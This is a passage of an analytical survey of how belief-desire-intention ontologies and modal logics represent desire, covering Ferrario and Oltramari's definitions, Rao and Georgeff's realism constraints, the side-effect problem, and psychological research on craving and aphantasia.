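In this ontology, a mental state is always about a *mental object*, which belongs to only one agent. MOB(x) means that x is a mental object. Ferrario and Oltramari classify mental objects by what must have existed before them. One object depends *historically* on another, written HD(x, y), if x can be present only if y was present earlier. The dependence is *direct*, written DHD(x, y), if nothing comes between them in the chain. A looser relation, GED(x, y), holds if x can exist only if y exists at some time or other.

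| Kind of object | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Percept (D4) | It depends on no other mental object | PRC(x) := MOB(x) ∧ ¬∃y (MOB(y) ∧ y ≠ x ∧ GED(x, y)) |
| Computed object (D5) | It depends historically on a mental object | COJ(x) := MOB(x) ∧ ∃y (MOB(y) ∧ HD(x, y)) |
| Computed belief (D6) | It is computed and depends directly on a percept | COB(x) := COJ(x) ∧ ∃y (PRC(y) ∧ DHD(x, y)) |
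| Computed desire (D7) | It is computed and depends directly on a belief, but not directly on a percept | COD(x) := COJ(x) ∧ ∃z (COB(z) ∧ DHD(x, z)) ∧ ¬∃y (PRC(y) ∧ DHD(x, y)) |
| Computed intention (D8) | It is computed and depends directly on a desire, but not directly on a belief or percept | COI(x) := COJ(x) ∧ ∃w (COD(w) ∧ DHD(x, w)) ∧ ¬∃y ((PRC(y) ∨ COB(y)) ∧ DHD(x, y)) |

The original formula for D4 omits the clause y ≠ x, although the accompanying prose includes the word "other". The definition needs the clause because everything trivially depends on itself in the looser sense, so nothing would be a percept without it.

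A state of desire is a state about a computed desire. For example, Homer wants a cold Duff beer. This desire might depend on his belief that the beer is more refreshing than a hot cup of tea.

It follows that every desire requires an earlier percept. By D7, a desire x depends directly on some belief z, and by D6, z depends directly on some percept y. Since x requires an earlier z and z requires an earlier y, x also requires an earlier y. But z comes between them, so x depends on y only indirectly.

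This is consistent with desires going beyond what the agent perceives, but it excludes innate desires. Ferrario and Oltramari suggest that agents who have not yet formed any beliefs might have innate ones. An innate belief would not depend on a percept, though, so by D6 it would not be a computed belief.

D7 specifies where a desire comes from but does not restrict what the desire represents. The hiker's desire to be on the hilltop could satisfy D7 even though she perceives the hilltop. Imagination is not one of the categories, and every mental object must be either a percept or a computed object.

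Under D7, something that a person imagines but doesn't want can count as a desire. Suppose that Noor believes hail is common in May, and the belief makes her picture hail flattening her seedlings. Her picture depends directly on a belief and not directly on a percept, so it is a computed desire. Memories cause the same problem. In another example from the paper, Dante sees Beatrice, believes that he has seen her, and later remembers having believed it. His memory derives from a belief, so it is a desire too. Any conclusion that someone drew purely from her other beliefs would also be a desire.

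The definitions also seem too narrow for intentions. Noor's intention to buy seedlings comes from both her desire to plant the garden and her belief that planting it requires seedlings. If the intention depends directly on both, D8 excludes it.

The underlying problem is that the ontology distinguishes desires from beliefs only by their objects. If Noor believes that Saturday will be dry and also wants it to be dry, she must have two mental objects that represent the same state. Only the belief's object is derived directly from a percept, but nothing in either object makes her favour a dry day.

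### Standing desires

Under A4, another of the 2004 axioms, the object of a desire lasts exactly as long as the mental state about it, and the same is true for percepts and intentions. But under axiom A3, the object of a belief can outlive the state that created it and remain in memory, where the agent can use it to form new desires and intentions.

This conflicts with the ordinary view that Noor still wants to plant her garden while she is asleep. Ferrario and Oltramari use a sleeping agent to illustrate how someone can have a stored belief when no mental state is about it. If sleep interrupts the state of believing, it is unclear why Noor's state of desiring, and therefore its object, would continue through the night. The simplest fix is to let desires and intentions stay in memory as beliefs do.

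Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier, in *Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention* (2020), avoid the problem by building on the distinction between standing and occurrent desires. They treat a standing desire as a disposition, which they call a *dispositional* desire, and an occurrent desire as the process that realises it, a mental process of wanting something to be the case. They treat belief in the same way. In their main example, John is at home on a winter's day and feels cold:

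1. John has a dispositional desire to be warm. He also has dispositional beliefs that pushing a button will turn on the heater and that the heater will warm the apartment. He has all of these even in hot weather.
2. He wonders whether to push the button, and his beliefs about the heater become active.
3. He now has to consider whether he wants the temperature to rise. This triggers his dispositional desire, which is realised in an occurrent desire to be warm.
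4. The occurrent beliefs and the occurrent desire are parts of a decision process, which produces an intention to push the button.
5. The intention is a disposition to act, and it is realised when he pushes the button.

The third step is only one possibility. Toyoshima and colleagues allow something other than an active belief to trigger a desire, but D7 does not. They also note that John's desire could be fully active and still not affect what he does, because his desire to save energy is stronger. They do not specify how he weighs the two desires.

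On this account, only occurrent desires can be experiences. John's dispositional desire to be warm is not an experience, just as a glass being fragile is not the same as it breaking. Some occurrent desires may not be experiences either, if a desire can be active without the person being aware of it, as with the man who wants a new inkstand.

The heater case explains when a desire is active, but not how John represents warmth he cannot feel. "Wanting something to be the case" is close to a synonym for desire, and Toyoshima and colleagues present it as an elucidation rather than a strict definition. They also take no position on whether John desires a state of affairs (his being warm) or just warmth.

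Their account of wishful thinking shows how a desire can influence a belief about an unseen state. Suppose John wants his lucky number to win the lottery and comes to believe that it will. His occurrent desire triggers a separate disposition, the wishful-thinking bias, which produces the belief. Under the 2004 definitions, a belief that came directly from a desire could count as an intention.

### World states in the BDI Ontology

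*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger ontology for sharing data on the web, with 22 classes and 71 relations. Beliefs, desires and intentions are three classes of mental state, and nothing can belong to more than one. Other classes cover agents, goals, plans, and the mental processes that create, change or suppress mental states.

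In the main chain, a belief *motivates* a desire and an intention *fulfils* it. A belief can also *support* an intention directly. In one of the stories behind the design, Mark, a computer science student, thinks he has passed all his exams until a letter tells him he has failed one. He changes his belief, comes to want to retake the exam, and forms the intention to register for the next sitting.

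Each mental state can have a start and an end time, so the ontology can record that Mark wants his degree throughout a night's sleep. It does not need the 2004 rule about how long a desire lasts. However, some of its axioms are too strong as general claims about people. They require every belief to motivate at least one desire and support at least one intention, which seems false for most of Mark's beliefs about geography.

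States that nobody perceives are harder to represent in the ontology. Every mental state must refer to at least one *world state*, which Zuppiroli and colleagues define as a condition of the environment as an agent perceives it. This definition fits Mark's belief about the letter, but not his desire to have passed the exam. Elsewhere they describe a world state as holding regardless of agents. Their formal axiom is also weaker than the definition, since it requires only that anything that perceives a world state be an agent, and so allows world states that nobody perceives. Even if such states are allowed, it would be odd to classify Noor's conversation with her dead grandfather as a condition of the environment.

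Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether the ontology would help a large language model reason about mental states. They started from a Microsoft dataset of more than 10,000 to-do items, which people had labelled with likely places and times. They kept the 47 items on which the labellers agreed most and built 13 test cases by hand. Nine tested whether the model could detect contradictions, and four whether it could describe mental states in the ontology's terms. They gave each case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with and without the ontology in the prompt.

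In two of the nine contradiction tests, the model caught a problem only when it had the ontology. The results were otherwise the same. One of the two prompts paired three tasks with places: checking into a hotel at home, buying water filters at work, and a workflow meeting in public. The model flagged the hotel with and without the ontology, but it flagged the water filters only with it. It is debatable whether this was an improvement, since people can order water filters from their desks.

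In one modelling test, a banking app notifies someone that Ghadeh has requested $250. The model produced a belief that Ghadeh had asked for the money, a desire to pay, and an intention to pay, and linked them in the right order. But all three refer to the same world state, the request. The state the person wants, in which Ghadeh has the money, appears only in the wording of a label. The ontology has a class for goals, which Zuppiroli and colleagues describe as desirable future states, but this output did not use it. A program reading the data could identify what prompted the desire but not what would satisfy it.

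Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility. They acknowledge that the sample was small, that they judged the results partly by eye, and that the design could not separate the effect of the ontology from the effect of a different prompt. The experiment found only two differences in nine cases and used a model that is now well behind the best, so it is very weak evidence that such an ontology improves a model's reasoning. It is better evidence that a model can put mental states into a form that lets people inspect them and see what the form leaves out.

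### Imagining and wanting

Noor can picture hail flattening her seedlings as vividly as she can picture them growing, but she wants only the growth. She might dread the hail, or picture it idly. Desires, fears and daydreams all involve imagined content, so a theory of desire must include something more.

One option is to include goodness in a desire's content, so that to desire something is to represent that it is good. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel rejects this in The Brains Blog's *Conative Phenomenology*, because when you want ice cream, you want the ice cream itself, not for it to be good. He puts the goodness in the attitude rather than in the content. On his view, a desire "presents-as-good" the ice cream, much as a belief presents its content as true.

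A desire's conditions of satisfaction support Kriegel's view. If goodness were part of the content, Noor's desire to plant the garden would be a desire that planting it be good. That desire could be satisfied even if she never planted the garden, since planting it might be good whether or not she does it. Placing the favouring in the attitude also lets Noor believe, desire and dread the same state of affairs, which is impossible in the 2004 ontology.

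This is a version of the view that desire is an appearance of goodness, but one can accept Kriegel's point about attitudes without accepting that view. Action-based and pleasure-based theorists could instead locate the favouring in the dispositions their theories describe, and this would also add nothing to the desire's content.

Kriegel uses the same approach to separate desires from decisions, which can also have the same content. For example, Jimmy wants a piece of cake but also wants to be slim for the beach. His desire for the cake presents eating it as good provided that nothing overrides it. When he decides to eat the cake, his decision presents eating it as good all things considered, and this settles whether to eat it.

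In a comment on the post, Josh Weisberg objected that he eats Cheerios every Saturday and would have taken the corn flakes if the box had been easier to reach. He decides on Cheerios, but they hardly seem to him the best choice all things considered. Kriegel preferred to say that even such a trivial decision presents its object as best, though he conceded that the case might be a counterexample. Weisberg also asked about someone who decides to go to Paris and cancels after hearing that the food is awful. Kriegel replied, more convincingly, that this person made a real decision and then changed her mind.

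### Whether desire needs imagery

The strongest case for linking desire to mental images comes from research on craving. *Imaginary relish and exquisite torture* (Kavanagh, Andrade and May, 2005) proposed the *elaborated intrusion* theory, which applies to everyday desires as well as to cravings for drugs and food. *Elaborated Intrusion theory*, by Andrade, May and colleagues, describes how something triggers a person's thought about coffee, for example. She often doesn't notice the trigger, so the thought seems to pop into her head. If it promises pleasure or relief, she may elaborate it by imagining the smell and taste. This is pleasant at first, but it also makes her more aware that she has no coffee, which leads to more imagining. Gabriele Oettingen's experiments on fantasies about the future examine a similar contrast between an imagined state and the present one.

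In this theory, a desire is the conscious elaboration that may follow an intruding thought, not the thought itself. Among people who were starting to address a drinking problem, 87% said that thoughts of alcohol sometimes came to mind and then vanished without any effort. According to *An Imagery-Based Road Map to Tackle Maladaptive Motivation in Clinical Disorders*, an unconscious trigger is not a desire either, because the person is unaware of it. The theory is more plausible as an account of occurrent desire than of all desire, because applied to all desire it would mean that Noor wants nothing while she sleeps.

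Several experiments suggest that desires compete with other tasks for mental capacity. In one, commuters on a train chose a three-course meal from a menu. Those who said that food easily tempted them wanted food more afterwards than the others did, and they more often chose chocolate over a pen as a reward. These differences disappeared when commuters did word puzzles after choosing their meals.

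The puzzles could have interfered with any kind of thinking, so studies that compare the senses are better evidence about imagery. Cravings for food and cigarettes involve more visual images than sounds, and imagining neutral scenes weakened them more than imagining neutral sounds did. Shaping clay out of sight also reduced desire more than verbal tasks did. These results suggest that imagery helps sustain a craving, unless the visual tasks were more absorbing. Andrade and colleagues predict the opposite pattern for activities in which sound is part of the pleasure, such as noisy sports. Finding that pattern would help rule out absorption as the explanation.

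Disrupting the images in a craving can weaken it, but this does not show that craving requires imagery. People with *aphantasia*, around 1% of the population according to Zeman (2025), have little or no mental imagery when awake, so they provide a more direct test. If desire required imagery, they should want much less than other people do.

In *Craving what you imagine* (2025), Peng, McCormack and colleagues compared the vividness of people's imagery with how much they generally crave food. The correlation was 0.12 in a first study of 291 people and 0.07 in a second study of 1,371, where vividness accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in craving. The vividness of visual imagery was not significantly related to craving in either study, while the vividness of smell imagery was weakly related to it in both. How often people used visual imagery in daily life was a somewhat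 better predictor, with a correlation of 0.19.

Peng and colleagues found no evidence that people without visual imagery crave food less. However, only about 24 people in the second study scored low enough to count as lacking visual imagery, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The questionnaires also measured how prone people are to cravings in general, whereas elaborated intrusion theory describes what happens during a particular craving.

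It is also unclear what people with aphantasia lack. In *Aphantasia and psychological disorder*, Cavedon-Taylor (2022) distinguishes three accounts: they have no imagery, they have imagery but cannot access it by introspection, or they cannot produce it at will. He tentatively favours the last, partly because many people with aphantasia report involuntary flashbacks. Since the images in a craving are usually involuntary too, someone with aphantasia might still have them. Cavedon-Taylor leaves open whether aphantasia protects against addiction.

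People with aphantasia may also have imagery in other senses. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) found that they reported less of it than other people, but not all of them lacked it completely. Those with aphantasia also described imagined future events as less vivid. A brain-imaging study of 14 people with aphantasia, covered in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, found traces of imagery that the participants did not experience. A defender of the imagery view could say that such unconscious images are enough for desire, but would then have to give up the claim that desire is an experience.

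*The heart's eye* (Cui, Kong and Zhang, 2025), a study of romantic feelings, suggests that imagery may matter more for keeping a desire going than for starting it. In a survey of 218 young adults, vividness of imagery had no significant relationship with how readily people developed crushes, but it correlated weakly (about 0.20) with how long the feelings lasted. Only six respondents met the criterion for aphantasia. Cui and colleagues then recorded brain activity and heart rate in 25 people with aphantasia and 25 with vivid imagery, and found weaker responses in those with aphantasia. But the task was to visualise romantic scenes, which people with aphantasia cannot do, so their weaker responses are poor evidence of how much they want romance.

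Some desires are hard to picture, such as wanting inflation to fall or a proof to be valid. A mental image of a graph or a page of symbols would not distinguish these desires from many others. Elaborated intrusion theory allows a desire to begin with a verbal thought, and in cases like these a person may represent what they want almost entirely in words.

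## Why a desire need not be feasible or consistent

Noor wants to talk with her grandfather again, though she knows she never will. She also wants to be at the lecture and on the run, though she knows she can't do both at once. Many designers of BDI agents allow an agent to have desires like these. In *GROVE*, a thesis on how agents should revise their intentions, Leask writes that desires need not be *consistent* (jointly achievable) or *realistic* (compatible with the agent's beliefs). Hexmoor's lecture slides, *BDI & Reasoning*, give the same rule. But some well-known logics impose both requirements on the operator that represents desire, so the rule and those logics can't both be right about the same mental state.

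### Wanting something before knowing whether it is possible

The most practical argument for the rule is that an agent can adopt a desire before checking whether it is feasible or consistent with its other desires. Leask imagines a rover on Mars on its way to collect several rock samples. It detects an interesting rock it had missed and adopts a desire to collect it. It then works out whether it can reach the rock, whether the rock will fit in with the others, and whether taking it would mean leaving another behind. It finds no obstacle and forms an intention to collect the rock. As it gets closer, it discovers that the rock is the tip of an enormous boulder, so it has to give up the intention.

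If the rover could desire only what it already believed feasible, it would have to run these checks on every rock in view, because nothing would single this one out as worth checking. A designer could instead give the rover a list of "candidates" and turn each one into a desire once it passed the checks. But the candidates would then play the role that desires play in Leask's example, and they could not be required to be feasible, for the same reason.

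Not knowing whether something is possible is also different from believing it is impossible. Leask describes a logic by van der Hoek and colleagues that has separate predicates for "can" and "cannot". An agent with incomplete knowledge may be unable to apply either predicate to a given action and goal. The rover is in this position when it first wants the rock.

Beliefs about feasibility also change. Suppose the lecture is full on Friday, and Noor therefore stops wanting to go. If someone cancels on Saturday morning, she may not even open the email offering a seat, whereas she would be much more likely to notice it and change her plans if she still wanted to go. Leask suggests that the rover might drop its desire for the boulder as well as its intention, but only because collecting the boulder is permanently impossible.

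The argument is weaker for desires that will never become feasible. The rover gains nothing by continuing to want the boulder. Noor's case is less clear, because wanting to talk with her grandfather may lead her to reread his letters, or to ask her grandmother about him while she still can. We could explain this by a separate, feasible desire to know more about him, but she may have that desire partly because she misses talking to him. At most, the example shows that an impossible desire can be useful, not that an agent should keep all such desires.

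An agent with limited time can't plan for everything it wants, so keeping infeasible desires can waste planning time. It can avoid most of this waste by checking feasibility when it selects its goals, without deleting the desires that fail the check.

### Wanting and wishing

Some philosophers would say that Noor only *wishes* she could talk with her grandfather. Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he observes that people can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, and for things their own efforts could not bring about, such as a certain athlete's victory. They *choose* only what they think is in their own power.

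Aristotle counted wish as a form of desire, and in this passage he was contrasting it with choice, so the passage gives little support to the view that a wish is not a desire. His "choice" follows deliberation and is mostly about means, which makes it closer to an intention. If anything, he supports requiring intentions, but not desires, to be feasible.

Archer treats wishes and desires as different kinds of "wanting". An outcome is *doable* if the agent can bring it about directly by deliberately exercising her agency. On Archer's definitions, a person desires what she wants and believes is doable, and wishes for what she wants and believes is not doable. She can desire a glass of wine, but she can only wish for the rain to stop or for the West Indies to win the Test match. On David Velleman's account, however, someone who wants the rain to stop has a desire as long as she believes it might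 stop. Noor's wanting the rain to stop is therefore a wish for Archer and a desire for Velleman.

Archer also argues that a desire can be incorrect. If he wanted to walk across the Thames because he falsely believed that he could, his desire would be incorrect, whereas a wish to walk across it need not be. He explains this by comparing desires with commands. "Shut the office door!" and "Do not shut the office door!" both presuppose that there is an open door, because they would be pointless without one. A command also presupposes that the person given it can carry it out. Archer thinks that desires have the same kind of content as commands, and so presuppose that their objects are doable even though they don't represent them as doable.

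The comparison with commands is not very convincing. People give commands for a purpose, which is why an impossible command is pointless, but they rarely decide to have a desire. Archer also gives wishes the same command-like content as desires, so this content can't by itself explain why only desires presuppose that something is doable. His definitions also leave out the rover, which wants the rock but has no belief about whether it can collect it, so its state is neither a desire nor a wish until it has checked.

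Ordinary language gives mixed evidence. "I wish I could talk to him" sounds more natural from Noor than "I want to talk to him". Harner and Khemlani write in *A theory of bouletic reasoning* that linguists define verbs such as "want" partly by their relation to what the person believes. In Irene Heim's influential 1992 account, for example, Noor wants to hear the lecture if, roughly, she prefers the nearest outcomes in which she hears it to the nearest ones in which she doesn't, starting from the situations her beliefs leave open. Her beliefs leave open no situation in which she talks with her grandfather, so the simplest version of this account leaves nothing to compare.

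The same version has trouble with Noor's desire for a dry Saturday. She is certain that Saturday will be dry, so her beliefs leave open no wet Saturday for comparison, yet she can still say that she wants it to be dry. People also use "want" for things they know to be impossible, as when a child packing a bag for school wants the holidays to last for ever. In Spanish, a speaker can express a wish by putting the verb for "want" in the conditional, which suggests that wanting and wishing are closely related.

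Much of this dispute is about what to call Noor's state. It does not resolve the earlier difficulty that, if wishes are not desires, a change of belief alone would turn her wish into a desire. It therefore still seems better to count a wish as a kind of desire.

### Accessible worlds

Logicians usually represent an agent's beliefs and desires with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. A world is *belief-accessible* for Noor if it fits everything she believes. She believes p, written BEL(p), if p is true in every belief-accessible world. Likewise, she desires p, written DES(p), if p is true in every world that is *desire-accessible* for her.

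In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and its branches represent choices that are still open. An agent who is unsure of the facts has several belief-accessible worlds. The logic therefore separates what Noor doesn't know from what she hasn't decided. Something is *optional* in a world if it is true on at least one path through the tree, and *inevitable* if it is true on every path.

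Suppose that Noor doesn't know whether the lecture has any seats left. She then has two belief-accessible worlds.

| World | Seats at the lecture | What she could do at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | Yes | Go to the lecture, run, or do neither |
| b2 | No | Run, or do neither |

In both worlds she can also choose whether to plant her garden in the morning, so b1 has six paths and b2 has four. The day is dry on all ten paths, and she talks with her grandfather on none of them.

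Rao and Georgeff show how to build such a model from a decision tree, a diagram in which an agent's choices alternate with chance events. They turn the possible results of a chance event into separate worlds and keep the agent's choices as branches within each world. They assign probabilities to the belief-accessible worlds and payoffs to the paths in the desire-accessible worlds. Both sets of worlds have the same trees, except that the desire-accessible worlds can leave out paths with no payoff. A model built this way cannot represent Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather, because no path leads to that conversation.

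### The three realism constraints

A logic need not take its desire-accessible worlds from a decision tree. Noor's could then include one in which her grandfather is alive, unless a further rule ties her desires to her beliefs. Rao and Georgeff describe three such rules in their 1995 paper. The conditions on worlds in the last column come from logicians' earlier work developing the rules.

| Constraint | In words | In terms of worlds |
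|---|---|---|
| Realism | If the agent believes p, she desires p | Every desire-accessible world is belief-accessible |
| Strong realism | If she desires to achieve p, she believes that p is an option | Every belief-accessible world has a desire-accessible *sub-world*, which is the same tree with or without some branches removed |
| Weak realism | If she desires to achieve p, she does not believe that not-p is inevitable | At least one world is both belief-accessible and desire-accessible |

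Realism comes from Cohen and Levesque's 1990 paper *Intention is choice with commitment*, and the other two constraints come from Rao and Georgeff's 1991 work. The names vary between authors. Meyer and colleagues call Cohen and Levesque's constraint "strong realism", while Rao and Georgeff call it "realism".

To apply the constraints to Noor, we can read each of her desires as a desire for an outcome to be optional. For example, her desire to run becomes DES(optional(she runs)).

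| Noor's desire | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Run | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
| Garden | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dry day | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
| Talk with her grandfather | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Strong realism excludes the lecture because Noor doesn't believe that going is an option. It is an option in b1 but not in b2, and she believes only what is true in both. Weak realism allows the lecture because she also doesn't believe that she will inevitably miss it. Strong realism therefore also excludes the kind of desire that the rover has when it first detects the rock, while weak realism allows it.

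Strong and weak realism rule out Noor's desire for the conversation with her grandfather, because she believes that it inevitably won't happen. Realism also rules out this desire if her desires must be consistent. She believes that the conversation is not an option, so by realism she desires that it not be an option, and she can't consistently desire that it be one.

Under realism, Noor must also desire to have every option she believes she has, including running and doing nothing all day.

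These results are less strange in Cohen and Levesque's own logic, where each world is a single line of events rather than a tree. Noor's ten paths would become ten belief-accessible worlds. She could pick those in which she hears the lecture, so she wouldn't have to want the run. In every world she could pick, though, it would be dry and her grandfather would still be dead, so she would have to "want" both facts. This makes some sense if the operator represents which available futures she has chosen, but it poorly describes what she would like to happen. Meyer and colleagues add that an agent in this logic can prefer that something now true become false later. For example, Noor must prefer her garden to be bare today, but she can prefer it to be planted tomorrow.

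Rao and Georgeff combine the possible relations between sets of worlds with the possible relations between trees to get twelve BDI systems, and they expect designers to choose among them according to purpose. Strong realism might suit an air-traffic system that should never aim for a landing time unless it knows the time is possible. Weak realism is better for someone like Noor, who can start planning for the lecture while she waits to hear about seats. Neither is a plausible constraint on desire itself, because both rule out her desire to talk with her grandfather.

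### Why the axioms exclude incompatible desires

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff allow incompatible desires in the prose but not in the logic. They exclude them with two standard axioms and a rule of inference for desire:

- **K:** if DES(p → q) and DES(p), then DES(q). Here "p → q" means "if p, then q".
- **D:** if DES(p), then not DES(not-p).
- **Necessitation:** if p is logically valid, then DES(p).

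Now suppose that an agent desires p and also desires q, where p and q are logically incompatible.

1. DES(p) and DES(q), by assumption.
2. p → not-q is logically valid, because p and q are incompatible.
3. DES(p → not-q), from step 2 by necessitation.
4. DES(not-q), from steps 1 and 3 by K.
5. Not DES(not-q), from DES(q) by D.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no agent in this logic can have both desires.

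Noor's lecture and run are a slightly different case, because only the timetable makes them incompatible, and the organisers could have arranged it differently. With K and D alone, she could desire both, because the run could start at five in all her desire-accessible worlds. The contradiction returns if we add any of the three realism constraints and take her to desire doing each thing, not just having the option. K and necessitation let us combine her two desires into a desire to do both. She believes this is impossible, and each constraint excludes desires for what she believes impossible.

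K and D allow a desire to talk with a dead grandfather, which is impossible to fulfil but involves no contradiction. If the logic treats mathematical truths as valid, however, they rule out a desire that pi be rational. By necessitation, everyone would then desire that pi be irrational, and by D nobody could also desire that it be rational.

Dropping D alone would not solve the problem. If Noor desired both p and not-p, then by K and necessitation she would also desire the contradiction "p and not-p". A contradiction implies everything, so she would then desire everything, including the destruction of her garden. A logic that allows incompatible desires must therefore also stop the agent from combining them, or from desiring everything that follows from the combination.

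Branching time partly solves this problem. A single tree can have one path on which Noor goes to the lecture and another on which she runs. If every desire-accessible world is like this, she desires that each be optional, and K and D produce no contradiction. Only DES(inevitable(lecture)) and DES(inevitable(run)) would conflict. Rao and Georgeff may have meant something like this, since they identify a system's objectives with particular paths through a tree. In their air-traffic example, a tree could then have one path on which an aircraft lands exactly on time and another on which the runway handles the most aircraft.

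But wanting an option is different from wanting to take it. Suppose Noor could have gone to the lecture or on the run, but spent the afternoon on the sofa. If her desires were only for the options, both were satisfied. Yet she wanted to hear the lecture and to run, and she did neither. Someone can also want an option without wanting to use it, as when a nervous guest wants to be able to leave a party early but hopes to stay.

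### The side-effect problem

An agent also need not want the known consequences of what it wants. Someone who wants to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts doesn't thereby want the pain. A logic has a *side-effect problem* if it implies that she does.

Realism and K together produce this problem. Let f be "she has the tooth filled" and p be "she is in pain". She believes f → p, so by realism she desires f → p. She also desires f, so by K she desires p. In terms of worlds, all her desire-accessible worlds are belief-accessible, and she is in pain in every belief-accessible world where she has the tooth filled.

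Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, solved this version of the problem by applying strong realism to goals. Strong realism requires a goal-accessible world for each belief-accessible world, but it also permits additional goal-accessible worlds that the agent doesn't believe possible. If fillings are painless in one of these, pain isn't a goal, because a goal must hold in every goal-accessible world. The agent still believes that the filling will hurt and can use that belief when planning, for example by deciding to take a strong painkiller with her.

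The same device prevents beliefs from turning into goals, so an agent who believes that the sun will rise need not have its rising as a goal. According to Rao and Georgeff, Cohen and Levesque's theory keeps side effects from becoming goals only if the agent will at some point stop believing that they follow, so an agent who wants a filling and always believes that fillings hurt would still have the pain as a goal.

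However, strong realism also prevents the patient from having the goal of avoiding pain. Each belief-accessible world still has a goal-accessible sub-world, and if she has the filling on every path in that sub-world, then she is in pain on every path. This is reasonable for a goal, because she believes that a filling can't be painless and has chosen to have one anyway. It would be wrong for a desire, because most people who go to the dentist would very much like it not to hurt.

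Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledged another limitation of strong realism in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*. Michael Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that you won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that you will. Rao and Georgeff concluded that Cohen and Levesque's logic captured some aspects of the thesis but left some side-effect problems unsolved, while their own solved the side-effect problems but captured only a weak form of the thesis. The lecture example shows this limitation, because strong realism forbids Noor from aiming to go while unsure about seats, even though she could reasonably do so.

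Weak realism has the advantages of both approaches. It requires only one world in common between the agent's beliefs and her goals, so the other goal-accessible worlds can include painless fillings, and Noor can still aim for the lecture. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that a system meets both requirements when its beliefs, desires and intentions overlap pairwise in this way.

None of the three constraints deals with side effects that follow by logic alone, because K and necessitation still require an agent to desire every logical consequence of what she desires. Suppose a woman wants firefighters to put out the fire in her shed. Firefighters can put out a fire only if there is one, so K and necessitation imply that she also wants there to have been a fire in her shed. This conclusion is as wrong as concluding that an agent wants the pain, and changing the relation between her desires and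 her beliefs does not prevent it.

### Weaker logics, or goals instead of desires

One remedy is to give desire a weaker logic. Rao and Georgeff considered this in 1991 for beliefs, goals and intentions. They noted that giving up K and necessitation and using Brian Chellas's *minimal models* would partly avoid the problem of unlimited logical consequences, but they kept the more traditional approach.

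A minimal model represents an agent's desires as a list of sets of worlds. The agent desires p if the set of worlds where p is true is on the list. Noor's list could have five items. One would be the set of worlds in which she hears the lecture and another the set in which she runs, and she would not have to combine them. The list could also include the set of worlds in which her grandfather is alive. The woman with the burning shed could want the fire out without wanting there to have been a fire.

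This fits ordinary desire much better, but it still can't distinguish desires that are satisfied in exactly the same worlds. If there is no possible world where pi is rational or two plus two equals five, then on this account a desire for the first is the same as a desire for the second.

Meyer and colleagues describe a logic by Su and colleagues that uses similar structures, in which an agent can't prefer the opposite of what she believes but need not prefer the side effects of what she prefers. As a result, a preference for "p and q" no longer implies a preference for p and a preference for q. This seems acceptable for desire, since a patient may want a filling and an anaesthetic together without wanting the filling on its own. But the rule against preferring the opposite of what one believes is still a realism constraint, so the logic would exclude Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather.

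Thomason (2010) makes a more useful distinction between *prima facie* desires, which an agent has before weighing them against other considerations, and all-things-considered desires, which represent her goals. He models prima facie desires as *defaults*, rules that yield a conclusion unless something blocks it. In the standard example, we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Noor would have one default in favour of the lecture and another in favour of the run. Together they support two acceptable conclusions, one with each event, and she needs a further step to choose between them. Her belief that her grandfather is dead would block the default in favour of talking with him, but the default would remain, just as a desire can remain even when it can't lead to a goal.

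The other remedy is to keep the axioms and have the operator represent goals instead of desires. K and D then no longer conflict with the claim that desires may be incompatible, and the realism constraints become tests that a desire must pass before the agent pursues it. This is closer to how the logic began. Meyer and colleagues point out that Rao and Georgeff first called the operator GOAL and renamed it DES in a later paper. The renamed operator kept the consistency requirement, which suits goals better than desires.

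Hexmoor makes the same shift in describing the agent that Bratman and colleagues designed, writing that desires are "in humans, not necessarily logically consistent, but our agents will be!" An agent with consistent desires has no step at which it chooses between conflicting ones, so someone else must have resolved the conflicts before giving it its tasks. A programmer might still reasonably prefer such an agent, since it has less to work out.

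Reading the operator as "goal" is the simpler remedy, and it removes the contradiction. The logical side effects remain a problem, because having a goal doesn't commit anyone to wanting everything that follows from it either. This reading also leaves desires out of the logic, so a model meant to explain where goals come from must represent desires separately, perhaps by a list or by defaults. Leask adds that some goals are not on the list of desires. A desire may be too general to act on, like Noor's desire to be a good neighbour, and she must then find a more specific goal.

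## The tests a desire passes on the way to intention

An agent whose desires may be infeasible or inconsistent has to test them before it acts. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, describe a naive agent that selects a desire and checks only whether it believes the desire is already satisfied. If not, it makes a plan and carries it out. On Saturday, such an agent might select the desire to talk with a dead grandfather and spend all six hours looking for a plan. It might also make separate plans for a lecture and a run that start at the same time.

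Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri proposed a much more careful procedure in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007). A desire goes through four stages (activation, evaluation, deliberation and checking), and its progress at each stage depends on the agent's beliefs. Castelfranchi had already argued in *Reasons* (1996) that beliefs determine step by step what happens to a goal, from its first "firing" until the agent satisfies it or gives it up. In *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (2006), a talk on the same model, Paglieri and Castelfranchi complain that BDI models mention only two such beliefs. In those models, an agent cannot rationally intend something she believes is already the case or is impossible. Paglieri and Castelfranchi list more than a dozen types of belief that affect goals.

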